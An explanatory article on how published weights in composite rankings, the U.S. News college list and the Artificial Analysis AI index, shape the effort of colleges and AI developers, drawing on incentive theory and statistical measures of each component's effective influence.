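# Composite ranking weights as incentives: from the U.S. News college formula to AI leaderboards

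## How U.S. News and AI indexes turn many measures into one rank

A composite ranking ranks institutions or products by a single score that combines several measures. Each measure is a component, and its published weight is the share of the total that the ranker assigns to it. The best-known composite ranking in American higher education is the Best Colleges list, released every September by U.S. News & World Report, a former news magazine that now publishes mainly online. A newer one, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ranks AI language models. The company Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and posts the results on a leaderboard, a public table of models sorted by score.

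U.S. News and AI indexes can't directly measure how well a university educates its students or how intelligent a language model is, so they use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for those qualities. For example, graduation rates stand in for good teaching, and solved physics problems stand in for scientific ability. A proxy usually rises and falls with the quality it stands for, but not always. A college can raise its graduation rate by teaching better or by admitting students who would have graduated anywhere, and its score goes up by the same amount either way.

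Publishing the weights lets outsiders check the ranker's arithmetic. It also lets everyone on the list estimate how many points they would gain by improving each component.

### The U.S. News formula

The college ranking began in 1983 as an opinion survey of college presidents, according to Wikipedia's *U.S. News & World Report Best Colleges Ranking*. In the late 1980s the magazine added statistics on admissions, faculty, money and graduation, gave the survey and each statistic a weight, and ranked colleges by the weighted total.

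U.S. News gets many of its figures from the colleges and others from the College Scorecard, a U.S. Department of Education database, according to UCLA Alumni's *UCLA's no. 2 public school ranking*. It sorts colleges into categories, such as national universities and liberal arts colleges, and ranks each category separately. The 2026 formula had up to 17 components for national universities and 13 for liberal arts colleges, according to WHDH's *MIT, Harvard in the top 5 of U.S. News*.

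Raw figures of this kind do not add up to anything, because a graduation rate comes in percent, a faculty salary in dollars and a reputation score on a five-point scale. So U.S. News next standardises each measure. The usual way to do this is to take the college's figure x, subtract the average m for the category, and divide by the standard deviation s, which describes how widely the colleges are spread around that average:

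z = (x − m) / s

An average college gets a z of 0, and a college one standard deviation above average gets 1, whatever the original unit was. U.S. News then multiplies each standardised value by the weight of its component and adds up the products:

total = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₇z₁₇

Finally, it rescales the totals so that the top college in the category scores 100, rounds them, and sorts the colleges from high to low. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read without changing the order. Rounding helps explain why ties are so common. In the latest edition, for example, three universities share ninth place.

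Suppose that national universities graduate 70% of their students on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that their average reputation score is 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.6. (These four numbers are invented; the weights, 16% for graduation and 20% for reputation, are real.) A university that graduates 85% of its students is one standard deviation above the average, so graduation adds 1 × 0.16 = 0.16 to its total. If its reputation score then falls by 0.1, its total falls by (0.1 / 0.6) × 0.20, or about 0.033, roughly as much as if its graduation rate had fallen by three percentage points. UCLA's reputation score fell by 0.1, from 4.4 to 4.3, as UCLA Alumni noted.

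How much of a gain in one component makes up for a loss in the other depends on their spreads as well as their weights, which is one reason a component's effective influence on the ranks can differ from its published weight. Standardising also makes every college's score depend on the averages of its category, so a college keeps its place if it improves exactly as fast as its rivals and can fall if it doesn't improve.

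Degree Choices, a college-comparison site, lists 17 components in the 2025 U.S. News formula for national universities, including the six-year graduation rate, weighted at 16%, and first-year retention, at 5%. The 2026 edition kept the same components and weights, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US News releases 2026 college rankings with few changes*. The full set for 2026 is as follows.

| Component, national universities, 2026 edition | Weight |
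|---|---|
| Peer assessment (reputation survey) | 20% |
| Six-year graduation rate | 16% |
| Graduation rate compared with the rate U.S. News predicts for the college | 10% |
| Financial resources per student | 8% |
| Faculty salaries | 6% |
| Graduation rate of Pell Grant recipients (low-income students with federal aid) | 5.5% |
| Pell Grant recipients' graduation rate compared with that of other students | 5.5% |
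| First-year retention rate | 5% |
| Graduates' debt | 5% |
| Share of graduates who earn more than a typical high-school graduate | 5% |
| Entrants' SAT and ACT test scores | 5% |
| Student-faculty ratio | 3% |
| Share of faculty who work full time | 2% |
| Four measures of how often other researchers cite the faculty's publications | 4% together |

The 2027 edition, which U.S. News released on 22 September 2026, still has 17 components, but "Earnings by Major" has replaced graduate indebtedness, according to The American Bazaar's *Princeton loses No. 1 spot after 15 years* (2026). The new measure uses graduates' earnings four years after they complete their degrees and compares people who studied similar subjects, so a college with many engineering graduates gets no automatic advantage over one with many teaching graduates. The article doesn't give the new measure's weight, so the table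 shows the last confirmed weights, and at least one of its rows is out of date.

Peer assessment descends from the 1983 survey and is still the heaviest component. WFU (2023), a presentation to the faculty senate of Wake Forest University, explains that presidents, provosts and deans of admissions rate the academic quality of the institutions they know from 1 (marginal) to 5 (distinguished). Kelchen (2023), in *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*, reported that the response rate fell from 68% in 1989 to 48% in 2009 and 30.8% in 2023. The rate was higher among national universities, at 44.1%, but a fifth of each university's score still depends on the opinions of a minority of those surveyed. A college can change this rating only by changing what administrators elsewhere think of it.

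Test scores, by contrast, carry only 5% of the weight, but a college has a good deal of control over them because it decides whom to admit. They are also the only component in the table that directly measures how selective a college is. The component is optional, and for colleges that no longer report SAT or ACT scores, such as UCLA, U.S. News calculates the total from 16 components.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

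The AI index is made up of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A single question or task in a benchmark is called an item. In version 5.0.1 of the index, current since November 2026, Artificial Analysis groups nine benchmarks into four categories and gives each category a weight of 25%.

| Category | Benchmark | What a model has to do | Weight | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
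| Knowledge Work (25%) | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce files for 91 tasks in simulated business projects | 15% | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Complete 657 office workflows across simulated business apps | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer 100 tasks from long professional documents | 5% | No |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make 132 changes to real open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Finish 66 computing tasks through a command line | 10% | No |
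| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out 70 research workflows through a command line | 15% | No |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer 3,000 factual questions, or decline to | 15% (10% accuracy, 5% avoiding false answers) | Yes |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 very hard academic questions | 10% | No |

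The last column shows whether each benchmark is a private test, meaning that its owner withholds the items or answers from developers. The college formula has no counterpart to this distinction. Language models learn from large amounts of text, and if that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, a problem called contamination, a model may be able to repeat an answer without being able to work it out. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 on 27 October, it said that 60% of the index relies on private test sets or held-out answers, a majority for the first time. The weights of the five private tests in the table add up to that figure.

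The choice of items also reflects saturation, which occurs when the best models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but at launch each of seven leading models solved the same 30 in all five attempts. Those 30 would have added the same points to each model's score, so Artificial Analysis counts only the other 40. It also removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience for the same version of the index.

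For most of the benchmarks the route from result to index points is a single multiplication. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, answered 68% of the HLE-Diamond questions correctly. At a weight of 10% that is

68 × 0.10 = 6.8 points

on an index that runs from 0 to 100. What counts as a correct item differs from one benchmark to the next, and some of the rules are harsh. A change to a piece of software scores zero on FrontierCode if it fails any one of the checks that would stop a maintainer from accepting it. On GDP.pdf an answer counts only if it meets every criterion for the task, and the best model managed that in just 33% of attempts.

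AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its result is not a percentage. Other language models act as judges there. They check each submission against a list of requirements, and they also compare pairs of submissions for the same task to decide which has the better analysis and which the better presentation. A statistical procedure turns the outcomes into an Elo rating, the kind of rating that chess players have. To fit it into the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5, another Anthropic model, has the top rating, 1812:

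(1812 − 500) / 2000 = 0.656

0.656 × 15 ≈ 9.8 points

Artificial Analysis anchors the scale by fixing the rating of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.5 at its medium setting, at 1000. By the same arithmetic, that model gets 0.25, or 3.75 points. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating for the index when it adds the model, so models added later don't lower it, though the company reserves the right to move the reference points as models improve.

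Competitors' results affect a college's score in the U.S. News ranking, but not a model's score on the AI index. A model that solves 68% of HLE-Diamond keeps its 6.8 points however well its competitors do, and can lose only its place in the order. The judging on AA-Briefcase slightly resembles peer assessment, because the judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the companies whose products are ranked. Artificial Analysis spreads the judging over all three to limit favouritism toward a judge's own model family.

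The weights also let us convert a small lead into gains on individual tests. Claude Opus 5.5 led the version 5 results with 58 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. A model can gain one index point by correctly answering another 10% of the HLE-Diamond questions, or by adding about 7 percentage points on FrontierCode, 20 on GDP.pdf, or about 133 rating points on AA-Briefcase. The weights alone do not show which of these gains would cost a developer the least.

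### Who reads the rankings, and what a high place is worth

Students and their parents are the main audience for the college list. The release of the 2014 edition brought 2.6 million visitors to the U.S. News site in one day, according to Wikipedia. The economists Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith estimated in 2011 that a rise of one place brings a college about 1% more applications. Colleges often move by much more than one place. In the 2027 edition, Stevens Institute of Technology climbed 21 places to 59th, while Rowan University dropped 22 places to 191st.

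Colleges behave as though the U.S. News list matters to them, including some whose leaders wish it didn't. Princeton held first place for 15 years until the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took it in September 2026, and Princeton's leaders had dismissed rankings as a "slightly daft obsession", according to The Daily Beast's *College Toppled From No. 1 Ranking After 15-Year Run*. MIT publicised the result on its own news site. *How Colleges Spin Rankings Outcomes* (Moody, 2026) describes many press releases that autumn in which colleges celebrated their results, even where they had slipped. Some institutions have stopped sending U.S. News the data it asks for, The American Bazaar reported, but many still use the list to attract applicants. These reactions suggest that college leaders would like a better rank, but they don't prove that the formula changes how a college teaches or whom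 it admits.

The AI index has a different readership. Artificial Analysis presents it as a tool for comparing language models and lists the cost of running each model beside its score, which buyers would want to know. The third-placed model, GPT-6.1 Sol, comes within four points of the leader at about an eighth of the cost per task, so a buyer who compares costs may well choose it. The top place presumably brings a developer attention and customers, but that benefit is harder to measure than a college's extra applications, and a developer can also compete on price.

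Do published weights change what colleges and AI developers do, for example when a ranker moves five points of weight from one component to another? The effect may be small, because a college's reputation and wealth change slowly whatever its president wants, and AI companies would try to build models that write good software even if no index existed. But a college can change its admissions policy within a year, and a developer can train a model on tasks like those in a benchmark.

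## Theory: how a weight directs effort

Economists developed most of the theory of such incentives by studying pay. An employer who offers a bonus for one part of a job usually gets more of that part and may get less of the rest. A published weight resembles a bonus rate, except that the reward comes from applicants who read the list, not from U.S. News. Indirect rewards can still create incentives. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, point out that teachers may have reason to teach to the test even if no bonus depends on it, because good scores can lead to a raise later.

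### A month of a developer's time

Suppose that an AI developer wants a high index score and has to decide what its staff and computers should work on. Write eₖ for the effort it puts into component k, Sₖ for the score that this effort produces, wₖ for the published weight and C for the cost of all the effort together, counted in index points. The developer chooses its efforts to maximise

w₁S₁(e₁) + w₂S₂(e₂) + … − C(e₁ + e₂ + …)

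At the best choice it can't gain anything by moving an hour of work from one component to another. So every component that gets any effort satisfies

wₖ × Sₖ′(eₖ) = C′

where Sₖ′ is the number of points that one more unit of effort adds to the component, and C′ is what that unit costs. In words, effort goes first to the component where the weight multiplied by the points gained per unit of effort is highest. The weight is only half of that product, so a small weight on a measure that is cheap to move can attract more effort than a large weight on a stubborn one.

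An index might include a document test weighted at 5% and a science test weighted at 15%. A developer could spend a month training its model for either test, using material that resembles the test's tasks without copying them, or spend it on general improvement, which raises every test score a little. The gains below are invented, but both weights occur in the Artificial Analysis index.

| How the developer spends the month | Gain | Weight | Index points gained |
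|---|---|---|---|
| Training for the document test | 20 points on that test | 5% | 1.0 |
| Training for the science test | 4 points on that test | 15% | 0.6 |
| General improvement | 0.8 points on every test | 100% | 0.8 |
| Training for the document test after it becomes private | 5 points on that test | 5% | 0.25 |

While the document test is public, the developer gains most by training for it, even though the science test has three times the weight. This small advantage would disappear if the ranker cut the document test's weight to 4%, because a month of training for it would then add 0.8 index points, no more than a month of general improvement. It would also disappear if the monthly gain in the test score fell from 20 points to 16. The gain probably would fall, since the easy gains come first and no score can pass 100. A developer might therefore train for the document test for a month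 and spend the rest of the year on general improvement.

Withholding the questions changes the developer's best choice even if the weight stays the same. In the last row of the table, a month of training adds only 5 points because the developer can no longer find practice material as similar to the actual questions, so general improvement becomes the best use of the time.

The same rule applies to a college, with gains measured in standard deviations. Entrants' test scores have a weight of 5% and the graduation rate has a weight of 16%, so a college gains more in the ranking by working on test scores if the same effort would raise them more than 3.2 times as much as it would raise the graduation rate.

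Competitors also differ in how much effort they need to improve. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) includes this difference in its model of people who respond to a scoring rule. For example, a student who is already good at a subject may need less effort to get better at it. The paper also covers the extreme case, in which a proxy is so easy to change that people put almost all their effort into it and the quality behind it hardly improves.

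### Tasks that nobody measures

The developer in the example neglects the science test because the document test pays better. Neglect can go further when a task doesn't enter the score at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard model of this problem. An employer hires a worker for several tasks and can't observe the work itself, only a measurement of each task that includes random error. The worker chooses the efforts e₁, e₂ and so on, at a personal cost that climbs faster the more the worker does. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a bonus rate bₖ for each measured unit of task k. The worker then sets every effort so that

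bₖ = ∂C/∂eₖ

which means that the bonus for a task equals the cost of doing slightly more of it. This is the developer's rule again, with a bonus rate in place of the weight multiplied by the points gained.

Holmstrom and Milgrom then let one task go unmeasured. Their example is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which standardised exams test, and higher-order thinking, which the exams miss. If the teacher is indifferent to risk, the best bonus for basic skills is

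b₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for thinking skills. C₁₂ measures how much work on one task makes it harder to add work on the other, and C₂₂ measures how quickly teaching thinking skills gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort on thinking skills that the teacher drops for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. So the school should pay the value of effort on basic skills minus the value of the effort on thinking skills it displaces. If the two kinds of effort are equally valuable and the teacher drops half an hour of one for each extra hour of the other, the right bonus is half the value of effort on basic skills. If teaching basic skills makes the other task easier, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay more than the full value.

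The best bonus is sometimes zero, however accurate the measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't write courtesy or attention to detail into a contract. They assume that the job is worthless without any such care, that an hour spent on punctuality is an hour lost to care, and that the contractor will put in some hours for a fixed fee. Any bonus for finishing on time then draws all the hours away from care, so the owner does better to pay only the fixed fee and ask for both.

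A ranker can't apply this remedy by reducing one weight, because the weights always add up to 100%. If U.S. News takes five points from test scores, it has to give them to another measured component, and the parts of a college education that the ranking doesn't measure still get no weight. The equivalent of a fixed wage would be no ranking, or one that applicants cared about less. The model is therefore more useful for predicting what a ranking may displace than for deciding how a ranker should respond.

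Incentives can also produce cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave students answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her performance rating. Contamination would have much the same effect on a model's score, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Distortion as an angle

A composite may cover every task that matters and still reward them in the wrong proportions. The economist George Baker, in papers of 2000 and 2002, measured this distortion as the angle between what an employer values and what the employer rewards. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, derives the result for a worker with two possible actions. The true value y and the measured performance p both depend on the effort that goes into each action:

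y = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + noise

p = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + noise

The worker is indifferent to risk, receives a fixed sum plus b for each unit of p, and bears a cost of ½e₁² + ½e₂². The worker therefore chooses e₁ = g₁b and e₂ = g₂b. The f's, which describe what is valuable, have no effect on that choice. The employer's best bonus rate is

b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (|f| / |g|) × cos θ

Here f and g are arrows with coordinates (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂), |f| and |g| are their lengths, and θ is the angle between them. If the arrows point the same way, cos θ is 1 and paying for p is as good as paying for y. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and paying for p produces nothing of value. The ratio of the lengths corrects for scale. If a little effort moves p by many points without adding much value, each point should earn a small bonus.

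*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) showed that, when the worker is indifferent to risk, the square of the cosine is the share of the best possible surplus (value minus the cost of effort) that the employer can still obtain with the distorted measure.

The developer's month can be put into these terms. Let the first action be general improvement and the second be training for the document test, and suppose that only general improvement is worth anything to users, so that f = (1, 0). While the document test is public, g = (0.8, 1.0), the index points that a month of each action brings. Then

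cos² θ = 0.8² / (0.8² + 1.0²) = 0.39

and even with the stakes set perfectly, the index can deliver 39% of the surplus that a perfect measure would. Once the test is private, g = (0.8, 0.25), the share rises to 91% and the angle narrows from about 51 degrees to 17.

These percentages assume that work on one task makes the other neither harder nor easier. As Gibbons notes, the formula leaves out the case in which two actions compete for the worker's attention. Budde extended the measure to tasks that affect each other, and gives an example in which the tasks make each other easier and the correct share is three quarters, although Baker's angle implies one half. In the developer's case, time spent on one task is taken from the other, and the choice becomes all or nothing. The developer spends the whole month training for the test while it is public and none of it once the test is private, so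 privacy matters even more than the rise from 39% to 91% suggests.

Baker's framework also explains why a good indicator can make a bad target. If nobody has yet trained for a benchmark, all the differences between AI models' scores come from general ability. A high correlation between those scores and users' own judgments of the models might be a reason to choose the benchmark, but it contains no information about g₂, the ease of raising the score by other means. Gibbons concludes that a performance measure is valuable if it leads people to do valuable things, and that a high correlation with true value doesn't guarantee this.

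The popular version of the idea is Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities try to use them for control. The law is not specific enough to predict which components of a composite will stop being good measures. In the example, both tests are targets and the science test has the larger weight, yet it remains a fair guide to ability because no developer finds it worthwhile to train for it.

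### When the right weights are enough

A ranker that combines several components can change their relative weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a ranker can choose weights that make people improve.

They illustrate the problem with a student whose grade combines a test and homework. The student has a fixed budget of effort and three ways to use it: studying, cheating on the test and copying the homework. One unit of cheating adds 3 to the test score, one unit of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and one unit of studying adds 2 to each. (In the full model the returns may diminish as effort grows; the arithmetic here keeps them constant.) On either piece of work by itself, dishonesty pays better than studying. With equal weights, however, the effects on the grade are

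studying: ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2

cheating or copying: ½ × 3 = 1.5

Studying is the student's best choice because it raises both scores. It remains at least as good as the alternatives as long as the test's weight is between one third and two thirds. If the teacher gives the test a weight of 80%, a unit of cheating adds 2.4 to the grade, and the student stops studying.

Whether suitable weights exist depends on how much effort the student needs to get the same scores without studying. Matching the effect of one unit of studying on both scores takes 2/3 of a unit of cheating and 2/3 of a unit of copying, or 4/3 units in all. Because this is more effort than studying takes, the teacher can find weights that prevent the swap. If a unit of studying added only 1 to each score, the swap would take 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of a unit. The student could use the remaining third to raise the scores further, so no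 weights would make studying worthwhile.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this test works in general. It compares the effort in a desired mix of actions with the least effort, spent in any way, that produces scores at least as high on every component. If the least effort is smaller, no scoring rule can induce the desired mix, provided that a higher score on a component never counts against anyone. If the two are equal, a weighted sum can induce it. So a ranker that can't find weights that work has to change the components, because a more complex formula for the same ones won't help.

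Applied to the developer, with 0.8 points a month on every test from general improvement and cₖ points from training for test k, the condition is

0.8/c₁ + 0.8/c₂ + … ≥ 1

Suppose that the index has nine tests and that the other seven are as hard to train for as the science test. For general improvement to be the best choice, the document test can have a weight of at most 0.8/20 = 0.04, and each of the other eight at most 0.8/4 = 0.2. These limits add up to 1.64. Since the weights only have to add up to 1, the ranker can keep every test within its limit. But if a month of training could raise the score on any of the nine tests by 20 points, the limits would add up to only 0.36, and no set of weights would make general improvement the best choice. The ranker would need at least 25 such tests, or tests that are harder to train for.

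*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) offers another way to measure the protection that breadth gives. It treats a suite of benchmarks as an election in which the datasets are voters and the models are candidates, so training a model on a dataset amounts to bribing a voter. For each model, the paper calculates the smallest share of the datasets that its developer would have to train it on to put it in first place. No efficient algorithm can find this minimum in the worst case, but it can sometimes be computed exactly for a particular suite.

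All this assumes that competitors know how much they will gain from each kind of effort. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead considers people who may not fully understand the rule or how one measure affects another. These people also want only to pass a threshold, so they have less reason to continue once they are safely over it. Colleges probably lack this knowledge more often than AI developers do. A developer can train a small model on practice material and see within days how much a benchmark score changes, while a college that changes its teaching waits years to see the effect on its graduation rate.

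Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that a ranker can protect itself by hiding the rule, because people can infer a good deal about it from the results, and secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. A private test keeps the weights public and hides only the questions, so it reduces cₖ without this drawback, at least until the questions leak.

### Why rank magnifies small gains

So far the developer has cared about index points. Many readers of a ranking look at places instead, and the value of a place depends on where the competitors stand. Lazear and Rosen (1981) wrote an early economic analysis of pay by rank, in which employees compete for a few top positions in a firm.

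On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, a gain of one point would have brought GPT-6 Astra level with the leader, while the same gain would have left GPT-6.1 Sol in third place. Further down a table, where entrants are often closer together, a tiny difference can move an entrant several places. If ten models are spread evenly over one index point, the 0.2-point difference between a month of training for the document test and a month of general improvement amounts to about two places. A college that jumps 20 places may likewise have changed very little.

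Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, describe this effect with a smooth curve. In their model, developers invest in several capabilities and want to win as many comparisons with rival models as possible. The benefit from a little more of capability k is

wₖ × the average of σ′(lead over each rival on k)

where σ is the probability of winning, given the lead, and σ′ is its slope. With the commonly used logistic curve the slope is 0.25 at a tie and about 0.018 when the gap is four units, so the same improvement is worth about 14 times as much next to a rival as it is far from one. The formula fits leaderboards that compare models in pairs, such as LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For a composite, the relevant gap is the one between the totals.

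Raman and colleagues also found that the leading group has become more crowded. Their data came from LM Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models. If the crowding continues, small gains will matter more, including those that come from training for a test.

Some competitors may care only about first place. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) assumes that a producer earns a reward only for having the top model in a list. But there are many lists, and a model with no chance of leading overall may still lead among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Colleges do something similar when they advertise their rank among public universities.

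Chance limits how precisely a developer can target a rank. If a model's true success rate on the 100 tasks of GDP.pdf is 33%, its result in a single run has a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points, or 0.24 index points at a weight of 5%. That is as much as the model in the example gained from a month of training for the private test. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) shows that ranking such noisy results systematically overstates the winner's score, because the top model has usually had some luck as well. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. Noise this large should make a developer less willing to pay for a tiny gain, which may not change the ranking, though a developer with several tests to choose from can add small gains together.

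### When a broad composite does no harm

A defender of composite rankings can accept this arithmetic and still consider a broad index harmless, or even useful. If general improvement raises the total with the least effort, a developer that cares only about its rank will work on general improvement, and stronger competition will produce more of it. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a review site that ranks restaurants by ratings and number of visitors. An owner can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food raises both numbers.

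In the developer's example, breadth fails as a defence because one test with a weight of 5% is easy to train for, even though general improvement beats training for the science test. A broad index therefore also needs to have no component that is too easy to raise for its weight. The damage is limited, because a component weighted at 5% can add at most 5 points to the index, and the developer returns to general improvement once the easy gains are gone. Whether the damage matters depends on how close the competitors are. In version 5, one point on the 100-point scale separated first and second place.

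Some responses to a weight fall between gaming and general improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of testing want three of them, which are working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. The other four are reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. A developer that moves staff from translation to coding because coding makes up a quarter of the index is reallocating. Its coding model really improves, but whether that is a good outcome depends on how much users wanted the translation.

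Common weights could in this way make all models alike. In Raman and colleagues' model, developers with similar methods end up with similar strengths, but lasting differences in what each finds easy to improve can keep their strengths distinct. In the paper's data, developers improved most in the categories where they lagged but kept some of their own strengths.

Finding out which case applies requires measuring how many points a month of targeted work adds to each component, and how many points a month of general improvement adds to all of them. It also requires a new test of the same ability from outside the composite. If a developer's score on the document test rises by 20 points but its score on new document tasks doesn't change, the training raised the score without improving the ability. If both scores rise, the 5% weight has encouraged useful work.

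Colleges and AI companies rarely publish what their efforts cost, but a change of formula can give outsiders indirect evidence, because it alters wₖ without changing how difficult the component is to move. If weights steer conduct, effort should shift toward components that gain weight, especially those that are easy to move. If general improvement is the best strategy under both formulas, conduct should stay the same. The rankings will probably change either way, because new weights applied to old data give new totals, so evidence of a response has to come from the components themselves in the following years.

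## Statistical tests of what the weights decide

A component with a large weight can have almost no effect on the order of a ranking. If every college graduated 70% of its students, the graduation rate would add the same amount to every total, so it would not affect the order even at a weight of 50%. A component's effective influence is how much of the difference between competitors' totals it accounts for, which depends on its weight, its spread and its correlation with the other components. Anyone who has the ranker's data can calculate this influence without knowing how colleges or developers respond to the ranking.

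### Calculating a component's influence

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace the usual formula to work on psychological tests by Stanley and Wang in 1968:

share of component k = wₖ × cov(xₖ, total) / var(total)

Here wₖ is the published weight and xₖ is the competitor's score on the component. The variance, var, is the square of the standard deviation. The covariance, cov, is large if competitors with a high score on the component also tend to have a high total. The shares of all components add up to 100%.

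Take an index of two tests with equal weights of 50%. The scores are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 10 points on test A and 2 points on test B. Then

var(total) = 0.5² × 10² + 0.5² × 2² = 25 + 1 = 26

share of test A = 25 / 26 = 96%

share of test B = 1 / 26 = 4%

Test B has half the weight but hardly any influence. Standardising both tests, as U.S. News does with its measures, would give each a standard deviation of 1 and therefore equal influence.

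But standardising does not remove the effect of correlation. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates professors on publications, teaching and administrative work, all standardised and equally weighted. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are uncorrelated with both. By the formula, publications account for 23% of the variance, and teaching and administration for 39% each, so a professor might fairly complain that research counts for less than a third.

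Because the shares in this formula can be negative and assume linear relationships, Paruolo and colleagues prefer to measure how much the variance of the total would fall, on average, if one component were the same for everyone. When the relationship is linear, this equals the squared correlation between the component and the total. They applied the measure to six indexes, including two world university rankings, and found that the published weights hardly ever matched it. Often no set of positive weights could have given the components their announced importance, because the components were too closely correlated.

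Effective influence explains the existing order, but a competitor deciding what to improve still needs the published weight. In the two-test index, a 10-point gain on either test adds 5 points to a developer's total. Test B looks unimportant only because everybody has nearly the same score on it, although such a narrow spread may be a sign that nobody can gain 10 points there.

### Why a saturated benchmark loses influence

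Artificial Analysis averages scaled scores without standardising them, so spread matters in its index as it does in the two-test example. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science both have a weight of 15%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on the first and 59% on the second when Artificial Analysis launched version 5. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model 26 index points behind, scored 28% and 13%. The two tests therefore contribute

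FrontierCode: (46 − 28) × 0.15 = 2.7 points

Terminal-Bench-Science: (59 − 13) × 0.15 = 6.9 points

to the gap between the models. With the same weight, the science test accounts for more than a quarter of the gap and the coding test for about a tenth.

If weaker models catch up on a test, it contributes less to the gaps between models' index scores, while its weight stays the same. This has already happened between the two leaders on half of HLE-Diamond. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both answered 78% of its 500 reasoning questions correctly, so those questions, worth 5% of the index, don't affect which model comes first. On the 500 knowledge questions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%, which gives Claude Opus 5.5 an advantage of 0.4 index points.

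A more complete case comes from Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, a test in which a model runs a simulated online clothes shop. The total gives 70% to business results, 20% to reliable service and 10% to continuity, which is the share of working periods that the model attends. All seven leading models in the test scored 1.000 on continuity. Putting the published averages into the formula gives the following influence:

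| StoreBench component | Published weight | Effective influence among the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 70% | 87% |
| Reliability | 20% | 13% |
| Continuity | 10% | 0% |

Continuity would matter again among weaker models. Raghuvanshi and colleagues ran a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, under a different setup, and it scored only 0.521 on continuity before they trained it further. A component's effective influence therefore depends on the group being ranked as well as on the formula.

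An AI index could standardise its test scores, but this can exaggerate small differences. If all models score between 97% and 99% on a benchmark, standardising makes that two-point range, which may be mostly chance, count as much as real differences on other tests. Standardised scores are also harder to compare from year to year, because the average and the spread change. Artificial Analysis has instead removed saturated questions, which restores the spread by making the test harder.

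### Did test scores matter more than reputation?

Standardising has equalised the spreads in the college ranking, so the dispute there has been about correlation. In *A principal component analysis of the U.S. News & World Report*, Webster (2001) studied the 1999 ranking and concluded that entrants' SAT and ACT scores were its most significant criterion. U.S. News weighted those scores at 6% that year and reputation at 25%. In *USNWR College Rankings Reexamined*, Webster and Mare (2005) repeated the analysis on the 2004 ranking of 126 national universities and reached the same conclusion.

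Both studies used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the measures that varies most across colleges. A measure that rises and falls with many of the others gets a large coefficient. Test scores are one such measure, with correlations in the 2004 data of 0.76 with reputation, 0.83 with the graduation rate and 0.84 with first-year retention.

Test scores led only narrowly, though, with 11.2% of the coefficient total, compared with 10.4% for the acceptance rate, 10.3% for the graduation rate and 9.4% for reputation. More importantly, the method calculates its own coefficients and never uses the published weights, so the results would have been the same even if U.S. News had given reputation a weight of 90%. The analysis identifies the measure that best represents a pattern common to all of them, not what produced the ranking.

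Webster and Mare also reported the correlations between the measures, so we can use these with the 2004 weights to calculate effective influence. The results are approximate because two measures with a combined weight of 10% are missing and the correlation table appears to use a rank for spending.

| Component, 2004 edition | Published weight | Share of the coefficients in the principal component | Effective influence | Correlation with the total |
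|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 25% | 9.4% | 32% | 0.89 |
| Graduation rate | 16% | 10.3% | 21% | 0.91 |
| Spending per student | 10% | 8.9% | 11% | 0.74 |
| Test scores | 7.5% | 11.2% | 10% | 0.91 |
| Graduation rate compared with prediction | 5% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.01 |

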